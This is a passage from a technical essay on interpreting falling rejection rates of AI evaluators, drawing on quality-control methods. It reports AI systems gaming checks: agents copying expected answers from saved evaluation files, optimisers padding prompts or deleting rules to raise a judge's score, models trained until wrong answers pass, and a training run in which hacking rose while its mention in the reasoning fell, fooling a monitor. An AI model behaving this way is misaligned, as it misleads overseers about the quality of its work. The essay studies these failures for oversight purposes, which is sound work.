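Earlier work in the same conversation can also lower an evaluator's rejection rate. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, gave three models mathematical solutions that human annotators had verified as correct, so any error a model reported was a false alarm. In some trials, the context included an exchange in which the model had checked and repaired a solution to a different problem. Compared with an unrelated exchange of the same length, this lowered the false alarm rate by 2.8 to 11.5 points in all 15 combinations of model and prompt wording.

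With a matched set of incorrect solutions, Mazaheri and Mazaheri found that the criterion had moved in all 15 combinations. No change in d′ was significant after statistical correction, but their test for d′ was only half as sensitive and could have missed a small change. On one model, the earlier repair lowered false alarms by 3.6 points, whereas an explicit instruction to be lenient lowered them by 1.8 points, a drop that could have been due to chance. Reading the evaluator's instructions would not reveal this kind of drift, since they were identical throughout.

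*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested 12 models with 5 to 50 earlier verdicts in the context, mostly "yes" or mostly "no". These verdicts shifted the next one by about five percentage points on average, and five had as much effect as fifty. Temkit describes the shift as towards the earlier verdicts, but the average score is negative, which the paper defines as a shift away from them. The direction of the effect is therefore less well established than its size. Evaluating each output in a fresh context, as Temkit recommends, avoids the problem.

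### An evaluator trained on older outputs

Some operators train a small model to judge outputs, using examples with known verdicts. As the models producing the outputs improve, those examples go out of date. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the effects in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using olympiad-style mathematics problems. They sorted models into an older, weaker group (17–26% of problems solved) and a newer, stronger group (42–50%). From each group they built pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer by the same model, and trained judges to pick the correct one. They trained nine judges for each group by combining three base models with three training methods.

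All nine judges trained on the older group's answers were less accurate on the newer group's, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Part of that loss may arise because stronger models make subtler mistakes, which are harder to judge. But when judges were tested on the same newer answers, those trained on newer answers beat those trained on older ones by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so outdated training does reduce accuracy, though sometimes only slightly. Nearly all the judges were also less accurate on questions they had not seen in training, by up to 10.2 points.

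An out-of-date judge has not drifted by the test at the start of this section, because it would give the same verdicts if an operator resubmitted old outputs. It now receives a different kind of output, so a lower catch rate here belongs with cause C, even if nobody has tried to get past the judge. Retraining the judge to fix this, however, does change its verdicts on old outputs. Singh and colleagues' retrained judges scored between 3.3 points worse and 2.1 points better on the older answers than the judges they would replace.

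### When the evaluator becomes more accurate

Drift can improve an evaluator while lowering its rejection rate. Suppose 20% of outputs are defective, and a new model version raises the catch rate from 80% to 85% and cuts the false rejection rate from 5% to 1%. The rejection rate then falls from 20% to 17.8%, and the escape rate falls from 5% to 3.6%.

In the running example, fewer false rejections can account for at most 4 points of the 9-point fall, but with a harsher evaluator they could account for much more. Ministral-3-14B, one of the models that Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested, reported errors in 69% of the correct solutions. An evaluator like that could reject far fewer outputs without missing any more defects.

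Even a plain shift in the threshold can be an improvement. Mazaheri and Mazaheri read 50 of the false alarms and judged 82% of them simply wrong, so they argue that the added leniency need not be harmful. Whether it helps depends on how bad each kind of error is and how common defects are, so an overseer needs some idea of the defect rate. Per 1,000 outputs, the higher threshold in the table avoids 34 false rejections and misses 56 more defects. That is worthwhile only if a false rejection is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a missed defect, which is unusual. If only 2% of outputs were defective, the same shift would avoid 42 false rejections and miss about 6 more defects, which would be worthwhile unless a missed defect were at least seven times as bad as a false rejection.

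People can tell a better evaluator from a more lenient one by examining the old outputs that it used to reject and now accepts. If it has only stopped making false rejections, all of these will be sound. If its threshold has risen as in the table, 56 of the 90 will be defective. People need trusted labels for this comparison, because an overseer who treats the old evaluator's verdicts as correct will count every corrected false rejection as an error.

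### When defects become rare

Human judges can become stricter over time, which can hide an improvement. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari et al., 2018) reports seven experiments in which people widened a category as examples of it became rare. In one, participants acting as an ethics board judged 240 research proposals. After the first 96, the researchers made unethical proposals less common, and participants began to reject more of the ambiguous ones. In experiments with coloured dots, people called more purple dots blue when blue dots became rare, even after a warning or when paid to be consistent.

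An evaluator with this tendency would become stricter as the producing system improved. Under cause A, the defect rate drops from 20% to 8% and the rejection rate should fall to 11%. If the false rejection rate rose from 5% to about 15% at the same time, the rejection rate would stay at 20%, so the overseer would see no progress.

Feedback can reverse the effect in people. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. As before, participants who received no feedback called more of the ambiguous dots blue. When the same people were told after each answer whether it was right, they called fewer dots blue. In both conditions the criterion moved and d′ stayed about the same. By analogy, human reviewers who are told about each false rejection might grow more lenient as defects become rarer,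 which would exaggerate the fall in rejection rates.

No published study appears to have repeated the experiment with a language model as the judge and defects that become rarer over a long series. If the model evaluates each output in a fresh context, it has no record of how common defects have been, so the effect could arise only if the model is retrained or its prompt is edited. The effect is possible when outputs share a context, but the closest evidence is mixed.

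Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, trained a very small neural network of an older type on a similar task. When one category became rare, the network assigned too few items to it, the reverse of the human result. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) tested language models on long texts with varying shares of harmful sentences. The models caught a smaller share of the harmful sentences when these were rare, which would also make a fall in rejections larger.

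Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, found a contrast effect more like the human one. Three language models each judged the same 30 research proposals in 200 shuffled batches, and all three were less likely to accept a proposal just after accepting another. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. Li and Ding did not vary the share of good proposals, but if that 6.4-point gap held as the rejection rate fell from 20% to 11%, it would add only about 0.6 points to the rate, far too little to hide the improvement.

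## Outputs adapted to pass the evaluator

Outputs have adapted to an evaluator if defective ones have become more likely to pass while the evaluator has stayed the same. This is cause C in the running example, where the catch rate falls from 80% to 35%. Rerunning the evaluator on old outputs would detect drift in the evaluator, but it can't detect this adaptation.

The catch rate can fall this far if the mix of defects changes. Suppose the evaluator catches 95% of obvious defects, such as code that does not run, and 20% of subtle ones, such as a wrong result in a rare case. At the start, 160 of the 200 defective outputs have obvious defects and 40 have subtle ones, so the evaluator rejects 152 + 8 = 160 of the 200, or 80%. If 40 have obvious defects and 160 have subtle ones, it rejects 38 + 32 = 70, or 35%, as in cause C.

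Selection alone can reverse the proportions of obvious and subtle defects. Of the 40 defective outputs that the evaluator accepts at the start, 8 have obvious defects and 32 have subtle ones. If the operator trains the producing system to imitate its accepted outputs, 80% of the defects it learns from are subtle. The training might also lower the defect rate, since only 5% of accepted outputs are defective. But if the system can't do the harder tasks any better, it will keep making as many defective outputs, and more of their defects will be subtle.

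Outputs can become adapted to an evaluator without any intention to deceive. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that keeping high-scoring outputs can be enough to favour outputs that benefit from the evaluator's mistakes, even if nothing in the process represents those mistakes. Some models do seem to take the evaluator into account. *why do models task game*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, reports that beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability affect whether DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task. But because selection alone can produce adaptation, an overseer who finds no such beliefs in a model still can't rule it out.

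Schools provide a well-known precedent. In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (1991), Daniel Koretz and colleagues studied a large American school district that had replaced one standardised test with another. Third-graders' average mathematics score fell by about half a school year when the new test came in, then climbed back over the next few years. When the researchers gave the old test to a sample of pupils, these pupils scored well below those who had taken it while the district still used it. Much of the rise on the new test was therefore specific to that test. Teachers had probably concentrated on the content and question formats they expected, which few people would call deceit.

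Adaptation and drift can also alternate. An operator may notice that bad outputs are passing and repair the evaluator. The producing system then adapts to the repaired version. Wahi calls this co-adaptation. If the repair and the new adaptation happen within one month, the change in the rejection rate reflects both causes B and C.

### How verdicts reach the producing system

Outputs can adapt by selection only if the evaluator's verdicts affect them, most directly through training. The operator can have the system answer each question several times, pair an accepted answer with a rejected one, and adjust the model to make the accepted answer more probable. The operator can also use the evaluator's score as the reward in reinforcement learning. Both methods change the model itself, so the effect persists in later outputs.

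A second path leaves the model alone. The system writes several candidates for each task, and the operator keeps the one that the evaluator scores highest. With n candidates, this can make any given kind of output at most n times as common. A defect found in 1 of 1,000 outputs could appear in at most 16 of 1,000 if the operator picks from 16 candidates. On a task that the system can't do, however, all the candidates are defective. The chance that the evaluator accepts at least one of them is then

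1 − sⁿ,

provided the verdicts are independent. With s = 80% and 16 candidates, that chance is 97%.

The same arithmetic applies to each attempt when the system can retry. Suppose the system in the running example gets up to three attempts at each task. As a worst case, assume that it never repairs a defect, so each retry of a defective output is also defective and has the same 80% chance of rejection. Assume also that retries of sound outputs remain sound.

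| | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective outputs submitted | 200 | 160 | 128 |
| Defective outputs accepted | 40 | 32 | 26 |
| Sound outputs submitted | 800 | 40 | 2 |
| Sound outputs accepted | 760 | 38 | 2 |
| **Escape rate at this attempt** | **5%** | **46%** | **93%** |
| **Share of defective items passed so far** | **20%** | **36%** | **49%** |

The evaluator catches 80% of defective outputs on each attempt, so a defective item passes within three tries 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), and the catch rate per task is only 51%. If the log keeps only the last verdict on each task, turning on retries lowers the rejection rate from 20% to about 10%, which is nearly the whole fall in the running example.

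The escape rates by attempt suggest that an overseer with time to read only a few accepted outputs will find far more defects by reading those that passed on a later attempt. Even if half of the retries repaired the defect, 12% of the outputs accepted on the second attempt would be defective, compared with 5% of those accepted on the first. This fits the finding that pull requests with more commits before merging more often needed a confirmed fix afterwards.

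The 49% figure assumes that attempts are independent, and it could be too high or too low if they aren't. If each task produces the same kind of defect on every attempt, the evaluator keeps rejecting the obvious ones, and only 31% of defective items pass within three tries. But if the evaluator explains its rejections, the system may learn to hide defects. If the catch rate dropped to 60% on the second attempt and 40% on the third, 81% would pass.

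*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes this risk in a system designed to prevent it. The system improves the prompts of AI agents that review contracts and code. One model proposes an edit and another grades it. The first model gets up to three attempts, with the grader's objections in its context. Wahi concedes that an edit accepted on the third attempt may be better, or may only be better at satisfying that grader. Six edits that the grader approved lowered the agents' pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%, and had to be reversed.

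Outputs can also adapt to the evaluator when the prompt is edited to raise the score. In one of Wahi's cases, a judge compared an agent's explanations with reference explanations and heavily weighted certain standard terms. An automatic optimiser changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent identified problems in contracts no more precisely than before.

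In another case, the edits made the agent worse. A data-loading error had labelled some non-compliant contracts as compliant, so when the agent correctly flagged missing tax clauses, the judge counted this as a false alarm. In response, the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. Wahi's figures come from single runs at one company, on test suites of 9 to 100 cases, so they show that such failures happen but give little evidence of how often.

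In Wahi's early tests, agents with access to files found saved results from previous evaluations and copied the expected answers. One agent passed all 47 cases in a suite this way, compared with 68.1% without access to the files. The copying was discovered because one case was faulty, and no honest analysis could have produced its expected answer.

Retries and multiple candidates can benefit from random errors, since some defective output will eventually pass by chance. Training mainly benefits from recurring errors, because only those reward the same behaviour repeatedly. But not every recurring error is exploitable. Wahi notes that if an evaluator gives every output the same undeserved bonus, choosing the highest-scoring candidate does no harm, because the ranking is still correct. The danger comes from bonuses that go to particular defective outputs that the system can produce.

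### Acceptance from 72% to 94%, accuracy near 20%

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how far training can raise acceptance without raising quality. The main model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, worked on grade-school word problems from GSM8K, a standard benchmark. In each of two rounds, it answered 128 training questions four times each and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou then trained it to prefer the kind of answer it had accepted. Zhou also checked the model's answers against the correct ones to measure accuracy, but did not use the results in training. To keep accuracy low, Zhou required a format that suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning.

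On 1,319 test problems, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, averaged over three training runs. Accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. An overseer with only the verdicts would have seen the rejection rate fall from 28% to 6% and might well have concluded that the answers had improved.

The same model wrote and judged the answers, so training could also have changed the judge, which would be drift. Zhou tested this by giving the wrong answers to a frozen copy of the original judge. On a subset of 128 problems, the copy accepted 65% of the wrong answers from the earlier round and 89% from the later one, so the outputs had adapted. The wrong answers that passed were shorter than before and tidily laid out, but contained arithmetic errors.

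Zhou calls the difference between the acceptance rate and the accuracy the judge–truth gap. In terms of the four shares used so far, it is

gap = d·(1 − s) − (1 − d)·f.

The first term is the share of all outputs that are defective and accepted, and the second is the share that are sound and rejected. The gap is largest when the evaluator accepts everything, so it can't exceed the defect rate d. In the running example, the gap starts at zero because the two errors cancel, and under cause C it is 9 points out of a possible 20.

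This ceiling follows from arithmetic, because an acceptance rate can't exceed 100%, although Zhou presents it as a prediction that experiments could refute. The experiments indicate how close the gap comes to the ceiling.

| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 21% | 79 points | 74 points |
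| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 32% | 68 points | 62 points |
| Qwen3-4B, word problems, reasoning allowed | 84% | 16 points | 9 points |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions | 89% | 11 points | −4 points |

The judge's verdicts, rather than the training procedure, caused the rise in acceptance. Training on the verdicts raised acceptance by 14 points and left accuracy flat. Zhou then repeated the training with the same procedure and data, but used the known correct answers as the reward. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy changed by less than 1 point.

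When Zhou had other models judge the same answers, they too accepted more of the wrong ones after training, which suggests that the new errors do not just exploit one judge's quirks. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from 48% to 57% for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, from 76% to 92% for Google's Gemma-3-12B, and from 57% to 77% for the larger Qwen3-14B. Even a panel that accepted an answer only if Qwen, Llama and Gemma all accepted it let through 55% of the wrong answers, so a panel of evaluators may be a weaker check than it looks.

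Choosing among candidates had a similar effect without any training. Zhou had a small Qwen3 model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and kept the one its own judge preferred. The gap grew from 20 points with one candidate to 59 points with 16, while the share of chosen programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou found that the order in which the judge works makes a large difference. Telling the judge to solve the problem itself and reject when uncertain helped little, and it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the submitted one, even though the submitted answer was visible throughout. When the judge solved the problem without seeing the submitted answer, it accepted about the same share of wrong answers and 97% of the correct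 ones.

A judge that solves a problem independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so the share of wrong answers it accepts can't exceed its own error rate, which was 7% on these problems. The judge that accepted 72% of wrong answers must have been letting the submitted answer influence what was supposed to be its own solution. An overseer could test other evaluators the same way. If an evaluator accepts wrong answers more often than it gets such problems wrong itself, its verdicts are not independent of the outputs.

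When Zhou used the independent verdicts as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The better reward stopped wrong answers from becoming more acceptable to the judge, but accuracy stayed flat here too.

Having the judge answer first works only if it can do the task. On the coding problems, this cut the gap from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters. For the smallest judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap widened slightly, from 59 to 64 points. The method also requires a final answer that a program can compare, which essays and advice don't have.

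### Twelve pairs of models and frozen judges

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained models against separate, frozen judges, so the judges could not drift. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, answered GSM8K problems, and the judge's score was the reward in reinforcement learning. Wang recorded acceptance in 11 of the 12 pairings of model and judge, and it rose in all 11. Averaged over repeated runs, accuracy on 200 held-out problems never rose more than 4 points above its starting level in any pairing, and it often fell.

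The table gives the results for the smaller model after 150 training steps. The last column is the catch rate, which Wang measured before training and again over steps 101 to 150.

| Judge | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% | 57% → 1% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 55% → 1% |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 33% → 11% | 60% → 91% | 55% → 9% |
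| Qwen2.5, 3B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 74% → 14% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 33% → 21% | 59% → 94% | 73% → 11% |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% | 72% → 24% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 84% → 53% |

With the 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge, the model eventually answered almost every problem wrong, and the judge accepted every answer. The strongest judge did best, but its catch rate still fell from 84% to 53%.

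The answers that passed look like ordinary schoolwork. In one that the strongest judge accepted, the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

Adaptation can also happen quickly. With the two weakest judges, the smaller model halved the catch rate within roughly 1,200 judged answers. With the strongest judge, the larger model needed about 6,000 answers to do so, and the smaller one usually had not halved the rate by the end of training. An evaluator that screens thousands of outputs a day could supply that much feedback within a day.

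Wang also trained both models on true labels to see how much of the flat accuracy the judges caused. The larger model gained 5.4 points, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 9.6, so the judges' verdicts do seem to explain its lack of progress under them. The smaller model gained 2.2 points, which could be chance. Its accuracy might have stayed flat under any reward in such a short training run, but that would not explain why it collapsed under the weaker judges.

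Wang's accuracy figures describe the answers a model gives when it always picks the most probable next word. When answers were written with the usual randomness, training on the verdicts did raise accuracy, by 13 points for the smaller model and 23 points for the larger after 50 steps with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge. The models were giving their most probable answer more consistently, without becoming able to solve more problems. This result combines causes A and C, because users of a system that samples its answers would have received fewer wrong ones, even as the judge caught a smaller share of those that remained.

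Both experiments used small models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and mostly grade-school mathematics. Current frontier models make few mistakes on such problems, so the effects may differ in size for them. But a frontier evaluator would be in a position comparable to that of the small models on tasks that are hard for it to check, which are often the ones where overseers most want its help.

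### A training run at Google

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking reached the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. Reward hacking means scoring well by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended, and overseers often monitor a model's reasoning for signs of cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026) say in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that the penalty reached the reasoning by accident.

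*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from section 3.4.5.2 that contains the main figures. Over the course of training, hacking-related wording in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If both measures track the same hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to about 46, and mentioned hacks fell from 89 to about 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown hacking falling by more than half while it was increasing.

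In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning during training, and hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's conclusion that pressure on the reasoning caused the earlier fall in such wording. It doesn't show whether that pressure also caused the increase in hacking, because the quoted passage gives no figure for hacking in the comparison run. The evidence also comes from only two small runs.

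A model's written reasoning may become misleading even without direct pressure on it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments with open models in which the trainers added a common penalty for straying far from the original model. With that penalty, the model learned to hack while its written reasoning described solving the problem properly.

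### When adaptation is unlikely

The best reason to doubt adaptation is that the verdicts have no way to influence the outputs. If nobody trains on the verdicts, uses them to choose among candidates, allows retries after a rejection or edits prompts in response, the outputs can't have been selected to pass. An overseer should also ask about indirect paths. Engineers who read the rejections may adjust a prompt by hand, and a company may train its next model on accepted work without realizing that this is training against the evaluator. Even without any such path, the catch rate can fall as the system improves and its mistakes become subtler.

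Adaptation also can't lower the rejection rate much when few outputs are defective. If the defect rate stays the same and the evaluator treats sound outputs as it did before, adaptation can remove only the rejections of defective outputs, which make up d·s of the stream. Adaptation alone can therefore explain a fall of 9 points only if the starting defect rate was at least 9%, or about 11% if the evaluator initially caught 80% of defects. An overseer who knows that only 3% of outputs were defective can rule out adaptation as the sole cause.

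Accuracy gives much less assurance about the defects that remain. When Zhou let the 4-billion-parameter model reason step by step, 84% of its answers were correct before training. After training, the gap was only 9 points, but the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers. A small gap is therefore not very reassuring if a single missed defect could do serious harm.

In Wang's experiments, a stronger evaluator made adaptation slower and shallower. Within each of the three model families that Wang compared by size, the larger judge kept more of its catch rate. But size alone is a poor guide across families. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the catch rate fell by 37% of its starting value for Qwen, 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo. Wang also cites Huang and colleagues (2026), who found that models could still exploit more accurate checkers of mathematical answers, especially after fine-tuning.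 A better measure of strength is probably whether the evaluator can do the task itself and reaches its own answer before it looks at the one submitted.

Adaptation may not occur even where the conditions favour it. Zhou repeated the self-judging experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B, changing only the random seed. Acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs, with no significant change in accuracy, and did not rise in the other two. An operator who finds no adaptation in one training run therefore can't assume there will be none in the next, even with the same model and settings.

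## Control charts and other methods from quality control

A control chart plots a rate over time, with limits that show how far chance alone would move it. *Introduction*, a textbook chapter on the history of quality control, traces the idea to 1924, when the physicist Walter Shewhart was interpreting inspection data from a Western Electric factory. He reasoned that some variation is inevitable in any stable process, but variation outside the stable pattern has a special cause that people can find and remove.

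A chart of rejection rates can show an overseer that something changed and roughly when, but not what changed, because causes A, B and C can all produce the same chart. To look for the cause, the overseer can compare the date of the change with the dates on which the operator edited the evaluator's prompt, switched on retries or retrained the producing system. A match suggests a cause but doesn't prove it, since companies often release several changes at once.

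### Building the chart

Suppose the evaluator judges 400 outputs a week and rejected 20% of them over a baseline period. If each output independently has a 20% chance of rejection, the standard error of the weekly rate is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400) = 2 percentage points.

On most charts, the limits are three standard errors from the centre line, which is also the default in SAS's statistical software (SAS, *Constructing Charts for Proportion Nonconforming (p Charts)*). The limits here are therefore 14% and 26%. A week at 11% is a clear signal, since it lies 4.5 standard errors below the centre. If nothing changes, a point has a probability of about 0.0027 of falling outside the limits (Maghsoodloo, *SPC or On Line QC*), which with one point a week means one false alarm about every seven years.

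The centre line should come from the baseline period and then stay fixed. By default, SAS estimates it from the plotted data, which can hide a slow decline. Suppose the rate falls by half a percentage point a week for 12 weeks, from 19.5% to 14%, and the chart covers only those weeks. The centre line would be 16.75% and the limits about 11% and 22%, so all 12 points would lie inside them.

The formula also assumes that verdicts are independent, which is often untrue. If the outputs come in groups of ten variants of the same task, and verdicts within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large. The limits should then be about 10% and 30%, and a week at 11% would not be a signal. The original limits would produce a false alarm about every 14 weeks.

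One remedy is to set the limits from the observed variation between baseline weeks. Western Electric's *Fundamental Principles*, part of the company's quality control handbook, describes a simple way to do this, which is to multiply the average difference between successive weeks by 2.66 and put the limits that far on either side of the mean. The average difference would be about 2.3 points for independent verdicts and 3.8 for the grouped ones, so the limits would be about 6 and 10 points from the mean.

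Even then, the false alarm rate is only approximate. The manufacturing consultant Baudin (2026) points out that the usual chart constants come from the bell curve, so the chance of a false alarm is different for other data. W. Edwards Deming, the statistician who taught these methods to Japanese industry from 1950, argued in *Probability as a Basis for Action* that nobody can compute the risk of a wrong decision about a process that will continue into the future. The limits are best treated as a rule for when to investigate.

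### Detecting a slow decline

The chart judges each week separately, so it can take a long time to detect a gradual change. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, instead adds up small deviations over many weeks. To detect a fall from 20%, the overseer might use

new total = max(0, old total + 19% − this week's rate).

The one-point difference between 19% and the baseline is an allowance for chance. A week at 17% adds 2 points to the total, and a week at 20% subtracts 1, though the total never drops below zero. The chart commonly signals when the total passes five standard errors, which is 10 points here. If a matching total tracks increases, the two together give about one false alarm in nine years, slightly fewer than the ordinary chart.

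Suppose the rejection rate falls by half a point a week, and every week's result lands exactly on its expected value.

| Week | Rejection rate | Change in total | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.5% | none (held at zero) | 0 |
| 2 | 19.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 18.5% | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.0% | +1.0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 17.5% | +1.5 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 17.0% | +2.0 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 16.5% | +2.5 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 16.0% | +3.0 | **10.5** |

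The CUSUM signals in week 8. The ordinary chart signals in week 13, when the rate reaches 13.5% and first falls below the limit.

Real results are noisier, so a single unusually low week can cross the ordinary chart's limit early. Allowing for chance, the ordinary chart has a 28% probability of signalling by week 8 and 57% by week 10, while the CUSUM has about a two-thirds probability by week 8. The CUSUM therefore typically signals about two weeks earlier than the ordinary chart, rather than five.

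The CUSUM has a larger advantage when the change is small and lasting. If the rate dropped to 18% and stayed there, the CUSUM would signal after about 10 weeks on average, and the ordinary chart after more than a year. The CUSUM also gives a rough starting date for the change, since the decline probably began soon after the total was last at zero. In the table, that date is week 2, one week after the decline actually began.

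### Repeated testing and e-processes

An overseer might instead run an ordinary significance test every week on all the verdicts since the baseline, and declare a change when the p-value drops below 5%. That 5% is the false alarm risk for a single test on a date chosen in advance. Each additional test is another opportunity for a low p-value to occur by chance. If the rate never changes, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 14% after 5 tests, 19% after 10 and 25% after 20. It rises towards 100% if testing continues indefinitely.

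An e-process is a measure of accumulated evidence that an overseer may inspect at any time without increasing this risk. It works like a gambler's stake in a fair game. The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets, output by output, that the rejection rate has fallen from 20% to, say, 15%. Each rejection multiplies the stake by 0.15/0.20 = 0.75, and each acceptance multiplies it by 0.85/0.80 = 1.0625. If the rate is still 20%, the average multiplier is

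0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 1.0625 = 1,

so the gambler has no expected gain, whatever rule decides when to stop. More generally, an e-process is any non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time if nothing has changed. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the probability that the stake *ever* reaches 20 to at most 1 in 20. The overseer can check after every output and declare a change at 20, with a lifetime false alarm risk of no more than 5%.

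A sudden fall to 11% would usually take the stake past 20 within about 135 outputs, well under a week's worth. With the half-point weekly decline, the rate is still closer to 20% than to 15% in the first five weeks, so the stake shrinks to about 0.0005. It then recovers to about 9 in week 10 and passes 20 in week 11, three weeks after the CUSUM signals.

The CUSUM is faster here because it resets to zero instead of carrying early losses forward, but the resets also guarantee a false alarm if it runs for long enough. An overseer who can easily check alarms may prefer the CUSUM. An e-process suits a decision that is hard to reverse, such as ending human review, though it still needs the right baseline and an allowance for grouped outputs.

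### Investigating favourable signals

Both limits on a control chart of rejections mark results that chance would rarely produce, so a point below the lower limit is worth investigating too, even though it looks like good news. *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (Deming, 1975) includes a factory chart with a downward trend in variability. The trend might have been a real gain in uniformity, but Deming still treated it as evidence of a special cause that the worker had to find.

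One of Deming's cases is a freight company whose 150 drivers made 617 recorded mistakes in a year. Seven drivers exceeded the upper limit of 12 mistakes, and they turned out to have driven unusually high mileages. Deming also asked whether the 102 drivers with four mistakes or fewer had easy routes or had found better ways of working that they could teach the others. The inquiry found no sign of easy routes, which made the second explanation more credible.

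The question about routes corresponds to asking whether a producing system was given easier work. Deming mentions another company that reduced its recorded defects by removing eight of its ten inspectors. A chart of those defects would have shown an improvement, but he remarks that this method works only until the defective goods come back with claims.

### Errors by inspectors

Inspection errors make a chart less sensitive. With a perfect evaluator, a fall in the defect rate from 20% to 14% would bring the rejection rate down to the chart's lower limit. With the evaluator in the running example, the same fall lowers the rejection rate only to 15.5%. A large improvement can therefore go unnoticed for weeks, while a change in the evaluator can trigger a signal at once.

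Human inspectors miss many defects. Deming (1989) writes in *Calidad, productividad y competitividad*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*, that inspectors can overlook up to 40% of errors, and that the share varies. On IndustryWeek's podcast *Quality Words from Dr. Deming*, the manufacturing specialist John Dyer cites a report that inspecting every product misses 25% of defects. Dyer and his co-host also warn that adding inspectors can make matters worse, because each may assume that another will catch the defect. Human approvers who know that an AI evaluator has already passed an output may make the same assumption.

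Inspectors also disagree with one another. Weigel asked students in a class at MIT to count the letter Fs in a text as if they were defects, and the students got different counts. Deming describes a more consequential case, in which a factory distributed the work of 17 operators at random among four inspectors, who examined 1,590 pieces over three weeks.

| Inspector | Pieces examined | Rejected |
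|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 13.0% |
| 2 | 410 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 390 | 5.6% |
| 4 | 390 | 15.4% |

Because the work was assigned at random, differences in the work can't plausibly explain such a gap. Inspectors 1 and 4 must have applied a different standard from 2 and 3. If the factory had given all the work to the two lenient inspectors, its rejection rate would have fallen from 9.6% to about 5% with no change in the product. Deming's remedy was to define a defect operationally, with a test and a criterion that everyone applies in the same way.

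Testing machines can differ just as much. In another of his examples, eight machines took turns testing about 3,000 items a day. Three of them passed about 66% of the items and the other five passed 54–57%. If an operator splits its outputs between two versions of an AI evaluator, the versions could differ in the same way, and the overall rejection rate would then change whenever the split did.

### Measuring agreement

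Manufacturers look for such differences with an attribute agreement study, where "attribute" means a verdict such as pass or fail instead of a measurement. Several inspectors each judge the same items, including borderline ones, at least twice. The items come in a new random order each time, and nobody sees the earlier verdicts. The results show how often inspectors agree with themselves and with one another and, if the items have trusted labels, how often each inspector is right.

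To compare two inspectors, Deming recommends a two-by-two table with one inspector's verdicts in the rows and the other's in the columns, so that agreements lie on the diagonal. He advises the person in charge to decide beforehand how much agreement is enough. He rejects significance tests for this purpose, because agreeing more often than chance would predict is far too low a standard.

Two evaluators that each reject 20% of outputs entirely at random would still agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

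kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

With 90% observed agreement, kappa is 0.69. If both evaluators' rejection rates fall to 11%, chance agreement rises to 80%, and the same 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.49. Raw agreement can therefore stay high as rejections become rare, even if the evaluators no longer agree on which outputs to reject.

Evaluators can also agree on a wrong verdict, as Zhou's panel of three models often did. Deming (1971), in *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality*, recommends re-inspecting small samples to check and improve the inspection. This second inspection can reveal shared errors only if people trust it more than the first.

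### Borderline items and the ten per cent rumour

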